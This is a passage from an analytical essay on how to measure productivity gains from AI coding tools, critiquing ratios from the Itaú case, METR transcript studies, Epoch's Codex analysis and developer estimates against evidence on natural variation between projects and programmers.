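| Features per engineer per sprint | 1.67 / 0.25 to 0.31 | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| Planned and actual engineer-weeks | 72 / 9 | 8 |
| Hours per point, using the project's own records | 8.93 / 0.46 | 19 |

The ratio of 4.1 probably comes from mistaking points per hour for hours per point. The project's own records list 2.20 points per hour and 0.46 hours per point. If each point had taken 2.2 hours, 890 points would have taken 1,958 hours. One engineer would have had to work 218 hours a week for nine weeks, which is impossible because a week has 168 hours.

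The paper explains that one set of figures isolates the stories completed by the one-person squad, while the other allows comparison with the squad's earlier work. It says the two sets "answer different questions" and should not be reconciled into a single number, but also that both come from the same underlying records. The larger figure could be right if it includes other people's hours, but it would have to include about 1,550 of them, the equivalent of nearly four more full-time engineers, which would contradict the paper's main claim.

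The ratio of 19 avoids this mistake but depends heavily on the points. At 8.93 hours each, 890 points would have taken 7,948 hours, or 44 weeks for four engineers working 45 hours a week, but the bank planned for 18 weeks. Either the plan was far too optimistic or a point on this project represented less work than a point on earlier ones.

The points may be unreliable. The paper acknowledges that front-end stories score higher than back-end stories that take similar effort, and that the mix shifted toward front-end work as the project went on. An AI agent also helped write the stories that the AI tool scored. If the tool gives more points to more detailed descriptions, the agent could have increased the apparent size of the project, just as verbose code increases a line count. The points also leave out some work, since setting up repositories and infrastructure earns none, which is why the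 first sprint looks slow. Measured against 8.93 hours, the ratio is 5 in the first sprint and 29 in the third.

The ratio of 8 doesn't depend on points, but it compares actual work with a plan. The reported saving in staff costs, from R$492,000 to R$60,000, is a ratio of 8.2, but it adds little independent evidence because paying for an eighth of the engineer-weeks at similar wages would produce about the same saving. The squad's past record of four to five features every four sprints suggests it would have needed four to five sprints for five features, not six. This gives a ratio between 5.3 and 6.7, although features can vary greatly in size.

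The evidence therefore best supports a ratio between 5 and 8. That ratio reflects both the use of AI and a change in team size. According to the paper, the schedule was shorter largely because the bank no longer had to coordinate specialists, so questions that used to take days of meetings took minutes. A single engineer without AI would also have saved some of that time. To separate the two effects, the bank would need to know how long this engineer would have taken working alone without AI. The follow-up studies proposed in the paper would not show this, because everyone in their squads of one, two and three people would use AI.

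The comparison also has to count other people's work the same way on both sides. A reviewer tested each feature before release, an accessibility specialist approved it, and somebody had to give the agents knowledge of the bank before the nine weeks began. The 405 hours appear to cover only the engineer's time. Leaving out the reviewers' time is fair if the four-person squad would have relied on them too, but the time spent setting up the agents should count as part of the effort with AI.

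### Four companies, one specification

Two well-matched projects can differ widely in effort even when neither uses AI. Direct evidence of this is rare because companies seldom pay for the same software twice. One example comes from the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, which needed a web system to track its research studies in the early 2000s. It invited 81 companies to bid, received 35 bids and hired four of the bidders to build the system separately and at the same time.

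*A Multiple-Case Study of Software Effort Estimation based on Use Case Points*, by Anda, Benestad and Hove, reports the teams' hours. All four teams worked from the same requirements, and each team had a project manager and two developers, each with at least three years' Java experience. Simula discouraged extra features and dealt with every team through the same issue-tracking system. Team members filled in timesheets daily, and a research assistant questioned any entries that looked unrealistic.

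A later paper, by Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, rates the quality of the four systems.

| Company | Hours estimated in bid | Actual hours | Reliability | Usability | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 587 | Good | Good | Good |
| B | 341 | 943 | Good | Fair | Poor |
| C | 100 | 431 | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| D | 650 | 829 | Fair | Good | Good |

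Company B spent 2.2 times as many hours as company C on a system that did the same things. If C had used an AI tool with no effect, and its hours had been compared with B's, the tool would have appeared to more than double productivity.

In the first paper, Anda and colleagues attribute the differences to how the companies worked. Company C started coding with little planning and told the researchers that designing for future changes was too expensive. B and D put much more effort into analysis and design. But quality explains only part of the gap. B spent the most hours and still produced a system that was hard to maintain, while A did well on all three measures with 587 hours.

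C also passed some of the work to its client, Simula. Simula's staff spent 155 hours answering questions and testing for C's project, and between 85 and 108 hours for each of the others. Counting the client's time reduces the ratio of B's effort to C's from 2.2 to about 1.8.

Simula deliberately hired companies with very different prices, which probably made effort vary more than it would have among four similar bidders. But it controlled much more than an analyst can when looking through a company's old projects, which will have had different requirements, clients and technology as well as different teams.

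The study also shows a risk in using a plan as the baseline, as the Itaú ratio of 8 does. All four companies needed more hours than they had estimated in their bids, between 1.3 and 4.3 times as many. If Itaú's plan was too low by a similar factor, the ratio of 8 is also too low.

### Differences between programmers

People who doubt a large AI ratio often point out that, long before AI, some programmers were said to be ten times as productive as others. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Grant and Sackman, published in 1967, in which the slowest of 12 professionals took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program.

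*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) found that the 28:1 ratio was wrong. It combined people who debugged at a terminal with people who waited two hours for each result. Within either group, the largest difference was 14 to 1. Some participants had also written their programs in assembly language, which is much more laborious, and without them the figure falls to 9.5 to 1. Construx's *Origins of 10X* accepts that the experiment mixed low-level and high-level languages, but still argues that there are large differences between programmers.

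The gap between the fastest and slowest person is a poor measure of how much people differ, because it grows with the number of people tested. Prechelt collected work times from 61 experiments or parts of experiments and split each group into a faster and a slower half. A typical person in the slower half took about twice as long as one in the faster half. Most of the participants were students, and many experiments accepted imperfect work, so the difference between professionals finishing a job properly may be larger. The differences between people were still much larger than the usual differences between the tools or methods the experiments compared.

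More recently, Bill Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute studied 494 programmers who completed the same ten exercises in a training course. In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), he argues that comparing the best with the worst is not very useful, since the worst may never finish, and that consistently superior programmers are hard to find. The Software Engineering Institute (2020) summarizes his work as challenging the belief that some programmers are inherently far more productive than others.

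Jørgensen reanalysed those exercises and three other sets of tasks in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*. On average across the tasks, the more productive half of the developers did 2.4 times as much work per hour as the other half. A developer who was more productive than 90% of the group was about four times as productive as one who was ahead of only 10%.

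Jørgensen also separated lasting differences between developers from differences that changed from one exercise to the next. In Nichols's data, 37% of the variation came from the same people doing relatively well on one exercise and relatively badly on another. The figure was 36% for 20 experienced professionals in Norway. So hiring the same developer for both projects makes a comparison fairer, but still leaves much variation that has nothing to do with AI.

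COCOMO II's ratings allow for differences between teams too. According to the USC Center for Software Engineering, a team with the lowest ratings for both its analysts and its programmers needs about 3.5 times the effort of a team with the highest:

(1.42 × 1.34) / (0.71 × 0.76) ≈ 3.5

These ratings describe whole teams, in which strong and weak members partly balance out, as they can't with a single developer. This matters for cases like Itaú's, which compare one carefully placed senior engineer with the average of a squad. If he was already twice as productive as his average colleague, a ratio of 8 would combine a factor of 2 for the engineer with a factor of 4 for AI and the smaller team together.

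### How large a ratio chance can produce

An analyst can combine all these differences into a single measure of how much effort varies between similar projects. Some projects take far more effort than most, so the calculation uses the natural logarithm of effort. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.7, about two-thirds of projects take between half and twice the typical effort. The value of 0.7 is illustrative, but it is close to the spread Brown and Cincotta found in hours per function point among larger projects.

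When an analyst divides one project's effort by another's, both contribute to the variation:

standard deviation of the log ratio = 0.7 × √2 ≈ 0.99

95% limit = e^(1.96 × 0.99) ≈ 7

If neither project used AI, the ratio of their efforts would fall between 1/7 and 7 in 95% of pairs. The second project would appear at least twice as efficient as the first in about a quarter of pairs, at least five times as efficient in 5%, and at least ten times as efficient in 1%.

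Better matching makes the range narrower. The table applies the same calculation to the evidence on developers and companies.

| What varies | Standard deviation of log effort | 95% of pairs differ by less than |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer, different exercises (Nichols's data) | 0.36 | 2.7 times |
| Four companies, same specification | 0.35 | 2.7 times |
| Different developers, same task (Norwegian professionals) | 0.45 | 3.5 times |
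| Different developers, same exercise (Nichols's data) | 0.59 | 5.2 times |
| Similar projects (illustrative) | 0.7 | 7 times |

The first row adjusts for differences in difficulty between exercises, which nobody knows so exactly on real projects. The tasks were also short, mostly taking a few hours, and on a longer project some of a developer's good and bad days should cancel out. The second row is based on only four numbers and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. None of these values can simply be applied to a company's own projects, but together they suggest that a factor of 2 or 3 is well within the ordinary variation between well-matched projects.

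A ratio of 10 from a single pair is harder to dismiss, because with a standard deviation of 0.7 it would arise by chance only once in 100 pairs. But it measures the effect of AI very imprecisely, since the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 70. With the closer match of the four-company study, the range would be about 3.8 to 27.

### Why striking cases exaggerate

These probabilities apply to a pair of projects chosen before the result was known. Published cases are different, because a company that has tried AI on many projects usually writes about the one that went best.

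Suppose 100 companies adopted a coding agent that exactly halved the effort of every project, and each compared one new project with one old one. With the same standard deviation of 0.7, about five of them would find a ratio of 10 or more, and the highest ratio would probably be above 20. Another 24 would conclude that AI had made them slower. If only the five companies with the highest ratios published, their readers would overestimate the effect by a factor of at least 5, even though the projects were real and the arithmetic was honest.

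A similar selection can happen inside one company. *How Itaú Deployed AI Across the SDLC at Global-Finance Scale*, a customer story from the maker of the AI agent Devin, says that the bank first tried to compare teams that used Devin with teams that did not. The bank dropped this comparison because teams kept finding new uses for the tool, and instead measured what happened when a team committed to it fully. The story describes a squad that delivered two releases in three months, which it presents as a doubling. The bank's reason for the change is understandable, but a squad that commits fully to a new tool may be more capable or enthusiastic than the rest, and the original comparison would have shown how other teams performed.

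The paper describes the one-person project as a deliberately unusual test of how far a team can shrink, and says that few engineers have the breadth of skills it requires. One author was both the engineer and the main observer. The figures may be accurate, but they are a poor guide to what the bank's average engineer would achieve.

Exceptional results also tend to be less exceptional the next time, an effect known as *regression to the mean*. A very fast project usually has both a good team and good luck, and only the team carries over. In the data that Jørgensen analysed, about 63% of the variation between developers was lasting. A developer who finished one task three times as fast as was typical should therefore be expected to finish the next about twice as fast:

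3^0.63 ≈ 2.0

The same effect can make the comparison project misleading. Managers are most likely to try a new way of working after a project has gone badly. If that project becomes the baseline, the next one will probably look better whether or not the team uses AI. A company that switched to coding agents after a disastrous year should also compare its new projects with projects from before that year.

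### What more projects would add

With several comparison projects, an analyst can average out some of the luck. The best average for ratios is the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to a project that took twice the typical effort and one that took half. If there are *m* projects with AI and *n* without, and effort varies equally in both groups:

standard deviation of the log ratio = standard deviation of log effort × √(1/m + 1/n)

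The table shows how far chance could move the estimated ratio in either direction, with 95% confidence, for two degrees of variation between projects.

| Projects with AI | Projects without AI | Loosely matched (0.7) | As in the four-company study (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.0 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 | Very many | 3.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
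| 10 | 10 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |

Adding earlier projects to the comparison helps only up to a point, because a single project with AI could have gone well by luck, and more earlier projects can't correct for that. Five projects with AI and five without are much better than one project with AI and a large archive of earlier ones. Close matching also helps a lot, since one well-matched pair is nearly as informative as five loosely matched projects on each side.

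The calculation assumes that the projects are independent. If the same engineer completes all five AI projects, the effect of his skill does not average out. A larger sample also does not remove a mismatch that all the comparisons share. If every earlier project included discovery and every new one is a rebuild, the average will be too high by about the same factor as the estimate from a single pair, but the range around it will be misleadingly narrow.

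Several earlier projects can also show how much a team's effort varied before it had AI. Anda and colleagues argue that researchers should compare the apparent effect of a new technology with the natural variation between similar projects. If a team's last six projects took between 8 and 10 hours per point and its first project with AI takes 4, the drop is worth noticing, but 4 would be within the usual range if the earlier projects had taken between 3 and 20.

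Itaú may already have most of the data for such a check. Its delivery platform records complexity points for each project, and the bank uses them as a standard measure across its squads. If it also has reliable records of hours worked, it could publish the range of hours per point among squads that worked without AI. That would show whether the squad that averaged 8.93 was typical or unusually slow.

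## Estimates of unaided effort made by developers

A team with no suitable earlier project can ask its developers how long the work would have taken without AI. The Pernambuco students did this for each phase of their project, and Lopopolo's "about 1/10th the time" is the same kind of judgement. Asking takes almost no time, and a developer can allow for details that a formula leaves out. But nobody can check the answer against a record, so a reader needs to know who made the estimate, when, and for what purpose.

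### When and by whom

If a developer writes down her estimate before she starts, the outcome can't influence it, but the estimate may describe a different product from the one she delivers. If she allows 200 hours for a reporting tool but delivers one with twice as many reports, the 200 hours are too few and the ratio of estimated to actual hours will be too low. If she waits until the end, she can estimate what the team actually delivered, but knowing how the project went may influence her estimate.

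That knowledge can distort the estimate in either direction. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that it was predictable all along. A developer who has seen the solution easily forgets the dead ends she would have explored by hand, so her estimate is too low. A large amount of finished code can make the task look bigger than it was, which pushes the estimate up. Developers also find it hard to say why a project went as it did. According to slides from Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, the reasons they give for estimation errors depend heavily on how they are asked and on whether the project succeeded. After a success with AI, they may credit the tool with time that a clear specification saved.

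*Anchoring* is the effect of a number on later judgements. *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates* (2016), which Jørgensen co-wrote, found that it strongly affects estimates of software effort. A developer looking back on an AI project has at least two anchors: the hours she logged and the gains she has heard other people claim. If the job took 30 hours and she has heard claims of tenfold gains, 300 hours will seem about right. People also prefer round numbers. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) finds this preference in almost all the data on short tasks. A developer who estimates "two weeks" has rarely ruled out nine or 12 working days.

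An estimator's interest in the result may also bias the estimate. A developer who is writing an article about her success with AI has a reason to estimate high, while one whose employer may cut jobs because of the result has a reason to estimate low. Outsiders may have no such interest, but they see only the finished program and not the meetings and rejected designs behind it. An analyst could ask several experienced developers to make separate estimates based on the requirements, without telling them how long the work took, and then to discuss their answers. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found in a controlled experiment that unstructured group discussion made experts' estimates less over-optimistic.

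### Which way estimates usually err

Developers who estimate ordinary projects in advance usually underestimate the effort. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) puts the average overrun at around 30% and reports that accuracy has changed little since the 1980s. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen) found that 60% to 80% of projects overran their planned effort or schedule. The average overrun in most surveys was 30% to 40%, far below the 89% in a well-known report by the Standish Group, a consultancy. Most of the estimates came from expert judgement.

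An estimate that is too low makes AI look less useful than it is:

reported ratio = true ratio / overrun factor

The overrun factor is the effort the work would have taken without AI, divided by the estimate of that effort. If the factor is 1.3, a true ratio of 5 appears as 3.8. An analyst who assumed the Pernambuco students had underestimated by the usual amount would raise their ratio from 9.3 to about 12.

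Applying this correction to every claim would be a mistake. Some of the average overrun probably comes from selection, since customers tend to accept low bids and managers tend to approve cheap projects. Estimates made after a project is finished don't go through this selection. The direction of the error may also depend on task size. In another set of slides from Simula, Jørgensen reports that developers overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones. A team that adds up estimates for 100 small tasks could therefore exaggerate its gain from AI, while a team that estimates the whole project at once could understate it.

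The word "estimate" is also ambiguous. Jørgensen's slides distinguish three meanings: the effort a project has a 30% chance of not exceeding, which is close to the best case; the effort it has a 50% chance of not exceeding; and the effort it has an 80% chance of not exceeding, which includes a safety margin. Suppose a task took 25 hours with AI and had a 50% chance of taking no more than 100 hours without it. With a plausible amount of uncertainty (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of effort), the ratio of unaided to AI-assisted effort would vary widely depending on which meaning was used.

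| What the developer has in mind | Hours without AI | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the best case (30%) | 77 | 3.1 |
| As likely too high as too low (50%) | 100 | 4.0 |
| A budget with a safety margin (80%) | 152 | 6.1 |

A developer who is used to quoting budgets may give the last figure without thinking, so the person asking should say which figure they want.

### Five versions of a drawing program

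*Jas*, a study published in June 2026, estimates both the effort with AI and the effort without it in hindsight. Jason Hickey used Claude Code to build five versions of a vector illustration program, in different programming languages and for different platforms. The program is similar to Adobe Illustrator but simpler, with 27 drawing tools. All five versions build much of their interface from the same 23,000-line specification, which describes the program's panels, menus and tools.

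Hickey did not track his time. He estimates that he spent 120 to 160 evening hours, based on when he saved changes and on his memory of working three or four hours each active evening. That range matches the 40 days on which the repository shows changes, so any evening he spent testing without saving anything would be missing. Testing by hand was the slowest part of the project. The colour panel, one of 14 panels, has 98 numbered manual tests, and running them once in each of the four main versions would take six and a half hours at one minute per test.

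Hickey estimates that without AI, a competent developer working full time would need one to two years to build a single version. He calls this conservative but does not explain how he reached it. At 152 hours a month, it comes to 1,824 to 3,648 hours.

| Work included in the estimate without AI | Hours without AI | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,824 to 3,648 | 11 to 30 |
| Four versions, with half the effort for each after the first | 4,560 to 9,120 | 29 to 76 |
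| Five versions, with full effort for each | 9,120 to 18,240 | 57 to 152 |

The last row is too high because a developer without AI could also have reused the specification. The first version would have settled most of the design decisions, leaving mainly the code for each platform to write. The fifth version is also much smaller than the others, at about 5,200 lines, and Hickey does not consider it complete, so the middle row leaves it out. The assumption that later versions need half the effort is only illustrative, but a fair comparison of the hours for everything he built requires something like it.

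The first row divides the effort for one version by the hours Hickey spent on all of them, so it understates how much AI sped up the work. It may still be the best guide to the time he saved, because he would hardly have spent years of evenings writing the other four versions without AI. He built several versions partly so that differences between them would expose mistakes, a method that engineers largely abandoned after the 1980s because it cost too much.

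Hickey's estimate is for a merely competent developer, but he has used drawing programs since 1990 and co-wrote a book on OCaml, one of the five languages. If he would have been twice as fast as that developer without AI, every ratio in the table should be halved. However, COCOMO II with nominal ratings gives about 22 developer-years for the 59,000 lines of the smallest main version, at least 11 times his estimate. The formula's figure was also far higher than the developer's in the Pernambuco project.

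Hickey writes that "the productivity ratio is not a measurement". He claims only that AI, used his way, increased what one developer can take on by "at least one and possibly two orders of magnitude", a range wide enough to be consistent with every row of the table.

### Memories of similar work

Developers can make a better estimate in hindsight if they have done similar work by hand. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to repeat published experiments from three fields on FABRIC, an international network of computers for research. They estimated how many hours the work would have taken by hand from their memory of similar past work.

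| Experiments | Hours with AI | Estimated hours without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of network congestion | 12 | 70 | 5.8 |
| Molecular dynamics | 6 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Genomics | 10 | 60 | 6.0 |
| Total | 28 | 155 | 5.5 |

The hours with AI include reviewing code, fixing errors and giving the agent new instructions. The AI cost about $34. Thareja and colleagues summarise the gain as four to six times, but warn that it is "not a measured speedup". The people who recalled the manual hours had also run the experiments with AI, which could have led them to overestimate those hours, and nobody repeated the work by hand. Thareja and colleagues say that a defensible figure would need a controlled study with independent researchers.

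The hours developers remember may also include work that was not completed with AI. The team did not finish the networking experiments on two newer versions of the software under study, and some of the genomics data was missing from public archives. If a fifth of the 70 hours for networking went to the unfinished work, the ratio for those experiments falls from 5.8 to 4.7. A biologist also had to explain which genomics scripts to run and in what order, because the agent couldn't work this out. The estimate without AI should assume the same help.

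### Estimates recorded before each task

Adevinta, a company that runs online marketplaces such as Leboncoin, avoided hindsight by collecting estimates in advance. In May and June 2025, 77 of its engineers in 14 teams tried one of three AI tools for four weeks on tasks from their normal workload. Before each task, the engineer recorded how many days it would take without AI and how confident she was in that number. Afterwards she recorded how long it had taken. Sánchez Hernández and Salvadó Ferrero (2026), in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of Software Engineering AI Tooling*, compare the totals for 165 tasks:

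time saved = 1 − total actual time / total estimated time

They also repeat the calculation without the longest 5% of tasks, all of which belonged to teams using the code editor Cursor.

| Tool | Tasks | Time saved (95% range) | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 44 | 42.5% to 44.5% | 1.8 |
| Cursor | 59 | 23.5% to 24.6% | 1.3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 54 | 0.5% to 2.7% | 1.0 |

These ratios compare calendar time, which includes days spent waiting for a colleague's review, so they don't measure efficiency. The ranges are also far too narrow. For 44 tasks to produce a range of two percentage points, the ratio of actual to estimated time could vary by only about 6% from task to task. Real tasks vary much more, and the article describes very large gains on many tasks and poor results on others.

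Underestimating the effort a task would need without AI makes the measured gain too small. If a task would take 13 days without AI, but an engineer estimates 10 and finishes in 6.5 with AI, she has saved 50% of the time, while the formula gives 35%. Sánchez Hernández and Salvadó Ferrero discuss the tendency to underestimate, but their appendix wrongly suggests that low estimates can inflate the gain.

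The Copilot teams help to correct for this bias. Most of the engineers had already used Copilot, so Adevinta treated those teams as a control group instead of taking AI away from anyone. Their tasks took almost exactly as long as they had estimated. If Copilot had no effect, the engineers' estimates were about right on average, and Claude Code's ratio of 1.8 needs little correction. If Copilot made them 10% faster, their estimates of the time needed without AI were slightly too low, and Claude Code's ratio rises to about 1.9. This assumes that all the teams estimated in the same way. Adevinta did not assign tools at random, and the engineers knew when estimating which tool they would use, so a team excited about its new tool could have estimated high.

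The estimated saving was greater for large tasks (about 30%) than for small ones (about 12%). Part of the difference may arise because engineers judged each task's size before starting work. An engineer who greatly overestimates a task is more likely to call it large, and will then appear to save a lot of time on it. An analyst can check for this by sorting the tasks by something other than the engineer's judgement, such as function points.

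### Asking many people

Averaging many people's estimates partly cancels out individual errors, but not errors that everyone shares. The answers can also depend greatly on the question. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median reported gains were three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value.

METR's range of 1.4 to 2 comes from three questions about value. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their employer would need to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to give equivalent answers, so that half the value would correspond to twice the time, but the results differed noticeably. METR flagged at least one answer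 from about two-thirds of respondents as possibly anomalous but excluded only ten people.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer. METR's own employees also reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about its earlier trial. In that trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR also considers it possible that its staff overcorrected, or that they do different work.

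METR was confident that two of the seven people claiming tenfold gains in value had exaggerated. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't match what it believed agents could do. Another respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity, not value. It had too little information to judge the other two. These checks suggest that very high answers deserve closer examination, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the median.

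### Comparing a team with its own estimates

An analyst can also use estimates without assuming that they are correct. In a method published in September 2026, Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, treats an estimate as a rough measure of a task's size and looks at how far a team usually exceeds it. If its tasks used to take three times as long as estimated and now take one and a half times as long, the team has doubled its speed:

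speed gain = (actual / estimated time without AI) / (actual / estimated time with AI)

If a team always estimates too low, the error affects both numbers in this division and cancels out. It no longer cancels out if the team's estimating habits change, and developers who expect AI to help may lower their estimates.

| Same task (invented example) | Estimate | Actual time | Actual / estimate | Apparent speed gain |
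|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 hours | 30 hours | 3 | |
| With AI, original estimate | 10 hours | 15 hours | 1.5 | 2 |
| With AI, lower estimate | 5 hours | 15 hours | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, the whole gain has disappeared because the team predicted it. Shore's solution is to record the estimate before deciding at random whether the team will use AI for the task. He also mixes tasks done with and without AI over the same period instead of comparing one year with the next. Companies often simplify approvals or bring business experts closer to developers when they introduce AI. These changes would speed up work anyway, so the tasks without AI should benefit from them too.

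The method needs many tasks because the ratio of actual to estimated time varies widely. Shore gives the example of 112 tasks from the video game *Star Citizen*, whose developers published their internal estimates and results. The typical task took about twice as long as planned, but some took many times as long. If the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.7, as in the previous section's example, and AI doubles a team's speed, a team that completes 50 tasks with AI and 50 without would usually measure a speedup of between 1.5 and 2.6 times.

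The *Star Citizen* data also shows a problem that random assignment can't solve. About a sixth of the tasks took exactly as long as estimated, and only two took less. Shore sees this as a sign that work grows to fill the time available. The method will understate the gain if developers with AI finish early and keep polishing until the estimated time is up, and overstate it if they hand over less finished work. He leaves later damage, including harder maintenance, burnout and dependence on one supplier, to *Measuring AI’s Unintended Consequences* (2026), and expects those measurements to be much less precise.

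Shore's method measures the average gain over a team's current tasks, but its records can also improve the estimate for a single project. If a team's tasks without AI usually take twice as long as the team estimates, a project it estimates at 100 hours would probably take about 200 hours without AI. This correction is most reliable for projects about as large as the recorded tasks, since developers may underestimate large projects by a larger factor.

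## Estimates of unaided effort made by language models

Working with a coding agent leaves a detailed record of what the developer asked for, what the agent did and what code resulted. An analyst can use a language model to estimate from that record how long the work would have taken by hand, instead of asking the developer. This is cheap enough to repeat for thousands of pieces of work.

The approach comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the study behind the 80% time saving discussed earlier. For each of 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed without AI and how many minutes the user had spent. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives their ratio.

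The times with and without AI are both guesses, and the conversation doesn't show what the user did afterward. The average task would have taken an estimated 1.4 hours without AI, so an 80% saving leaves about 17 minutes. If the user then spent another 17 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the ratio of unaided to aided time falls from 5 to 2.5. Later studies of programmers kept the estimate of unaided time but stopped asking a model how long people had worked.

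### From a work session to a number of hours

In February 2026 METR published a study of coding agents, the source of the "time savings factor" mentioned in the second section. The study covers 5,305 transcripts, or session records, that seven METR technical staff produced with Claude Code in January.

Many transcripts were long, so OpenAI's GPT-4o first summarised what the agent had done between the user's messages, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then used the user's reactions in the shortened transcript to separate successful requests from failed ones. "Looks good" or a move to a new topic counted as success, and "try again" counted as failure. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results.

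METR instructed GPT-5 not to count time for failed or abandoned requests, or for work that was needed only because of the AI, such as configuring an agent, asking it to explain the code or repairing trivial bugs it introduced. When the agent produced a long design document, GPT-5 was to count the time an engineer would need to reach the design, but not the time to write the document.

METR calculated the hours worked with AI from the times of the user's messages. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the user typed at least one message. If the user typed to three agents in the same window, that window still counted as ten minutes.

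An invented session shows how the two sides fit together.

| Part of the session | Time with AI | Estimated time without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring the agent | 10 minutes | 0 |
| A data import that works | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Repairing a bug the agent introduced | 10 minutes | 0 |
| A chart the developer gives up on | 20 minutes | 0 |
| Total | 70 minutes | 6 hours |

The ratio of estimated effort without AI to effort with AI is 5.1. For the data import alone it would be 12, which is closer to what a developer might remember. The method has the advantage of counting time lost to failures, but its estimate for the work without AI includes no failures.

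The ten-minute windows can miss work, however. If a developer types a message at 9:02, reads the agent's code for 45 minutes and replies at 9:47, the rule counts only 20 minutes. Developers who spend long periods reviewing code will therefore probably appear faster than they are. The rule can also overcount, because a one-word reply counts as ten minutes.

### Seven engineers and their agents

METR calculated a savings ratio for each person and day. The best estimates for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, and the range widened to about 1.5 to 13 once METR allowed for variation between days.

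| Person | Average number of main agents at once | Hours using Claude Code per active day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher ratios. Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open. He wrote detailed plans that included instructions for checking the result, so agents could sometimes work for one to three hours while he started others. But he also used Claude Code far more than anyone else, and seven people are too few to separate the effect of parallel agents from differences in skill or kind of work. METR does not conclude that parallel agents caused the higher ratios, and notes that the extra tasks may be worth less.

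Person A's numbers are hard to interpret when multiplied out. If his 11.3 hours a day are the hours used in the ratio, GPT-5's estimates imply about 130 hours of unaided work per active day, or more than 22 person-months over his 26 active days. In the session with his highest ratio, 196, he sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand, but an engineer without AI might have tried three or four of the tools and picked one.

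To check GPT-5's estimates, METR compared them with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken without AI, and another did the same for eight transcripts using the resulting pull requests and issues. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and usually higher. If they were double the true time for everyone, person G would have gained almost nothing from AI.

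METR suggests several reasons for the high estimates. GPT-5 tended to treat a request as successful when the user left without complaining, even though its instructions included a counterexample. It processed one transcript at a time, so it could count work that the user undid or repeated in a later session. The staff were mostly doing work they specialised in, which they could have finished sooner than a general software engineer.

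Several of the staff also estimated, after some working days, how many times faster Claude Code had made them. Every answer was below the ratio based on GPT-5's estimates, and most were below that ratio's 90% confidence range. METR's staff may have been unusually cautious, as in its survey, but their answers give no reason to think that GPT-5's estimates were too low.

### Merged changes to OpenAI's Codex

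Unlike transcripts, the code of many projects is public. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published an analysis of the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It covers 7,524 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that OpenAI merged between April 2025 and June 2026. The main results concern 41 core contributors, identified by their permission to change the repository directly.

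Three models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long each change would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. They based their estimates on the change's title, description, number of lines in each file, commit messages and a sample of the code. Epoch divided the median estimate equally among the days when the contributors made commits, then added up the hours for each contributor on each day.

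The models couldn't detect whether someone had written the code elsewhere. A contributor who copies a finished program into the repository would seem to have done months of work in a day. Epoch therefore removed six changes that imported outside code or restored code from an earlier change, including the first import of the Rust version of Codex.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
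|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day, so Epoch treats the growth in the last column as a sign of help from AI. Its headline comparison, a rise from 2.0% to 8.2%, starts from only two of 101 contributor-days. The second half of 2025 is a better starting point, with about nine such days out of 1,000. From there, the share rose about ninefold instead of fourfold.

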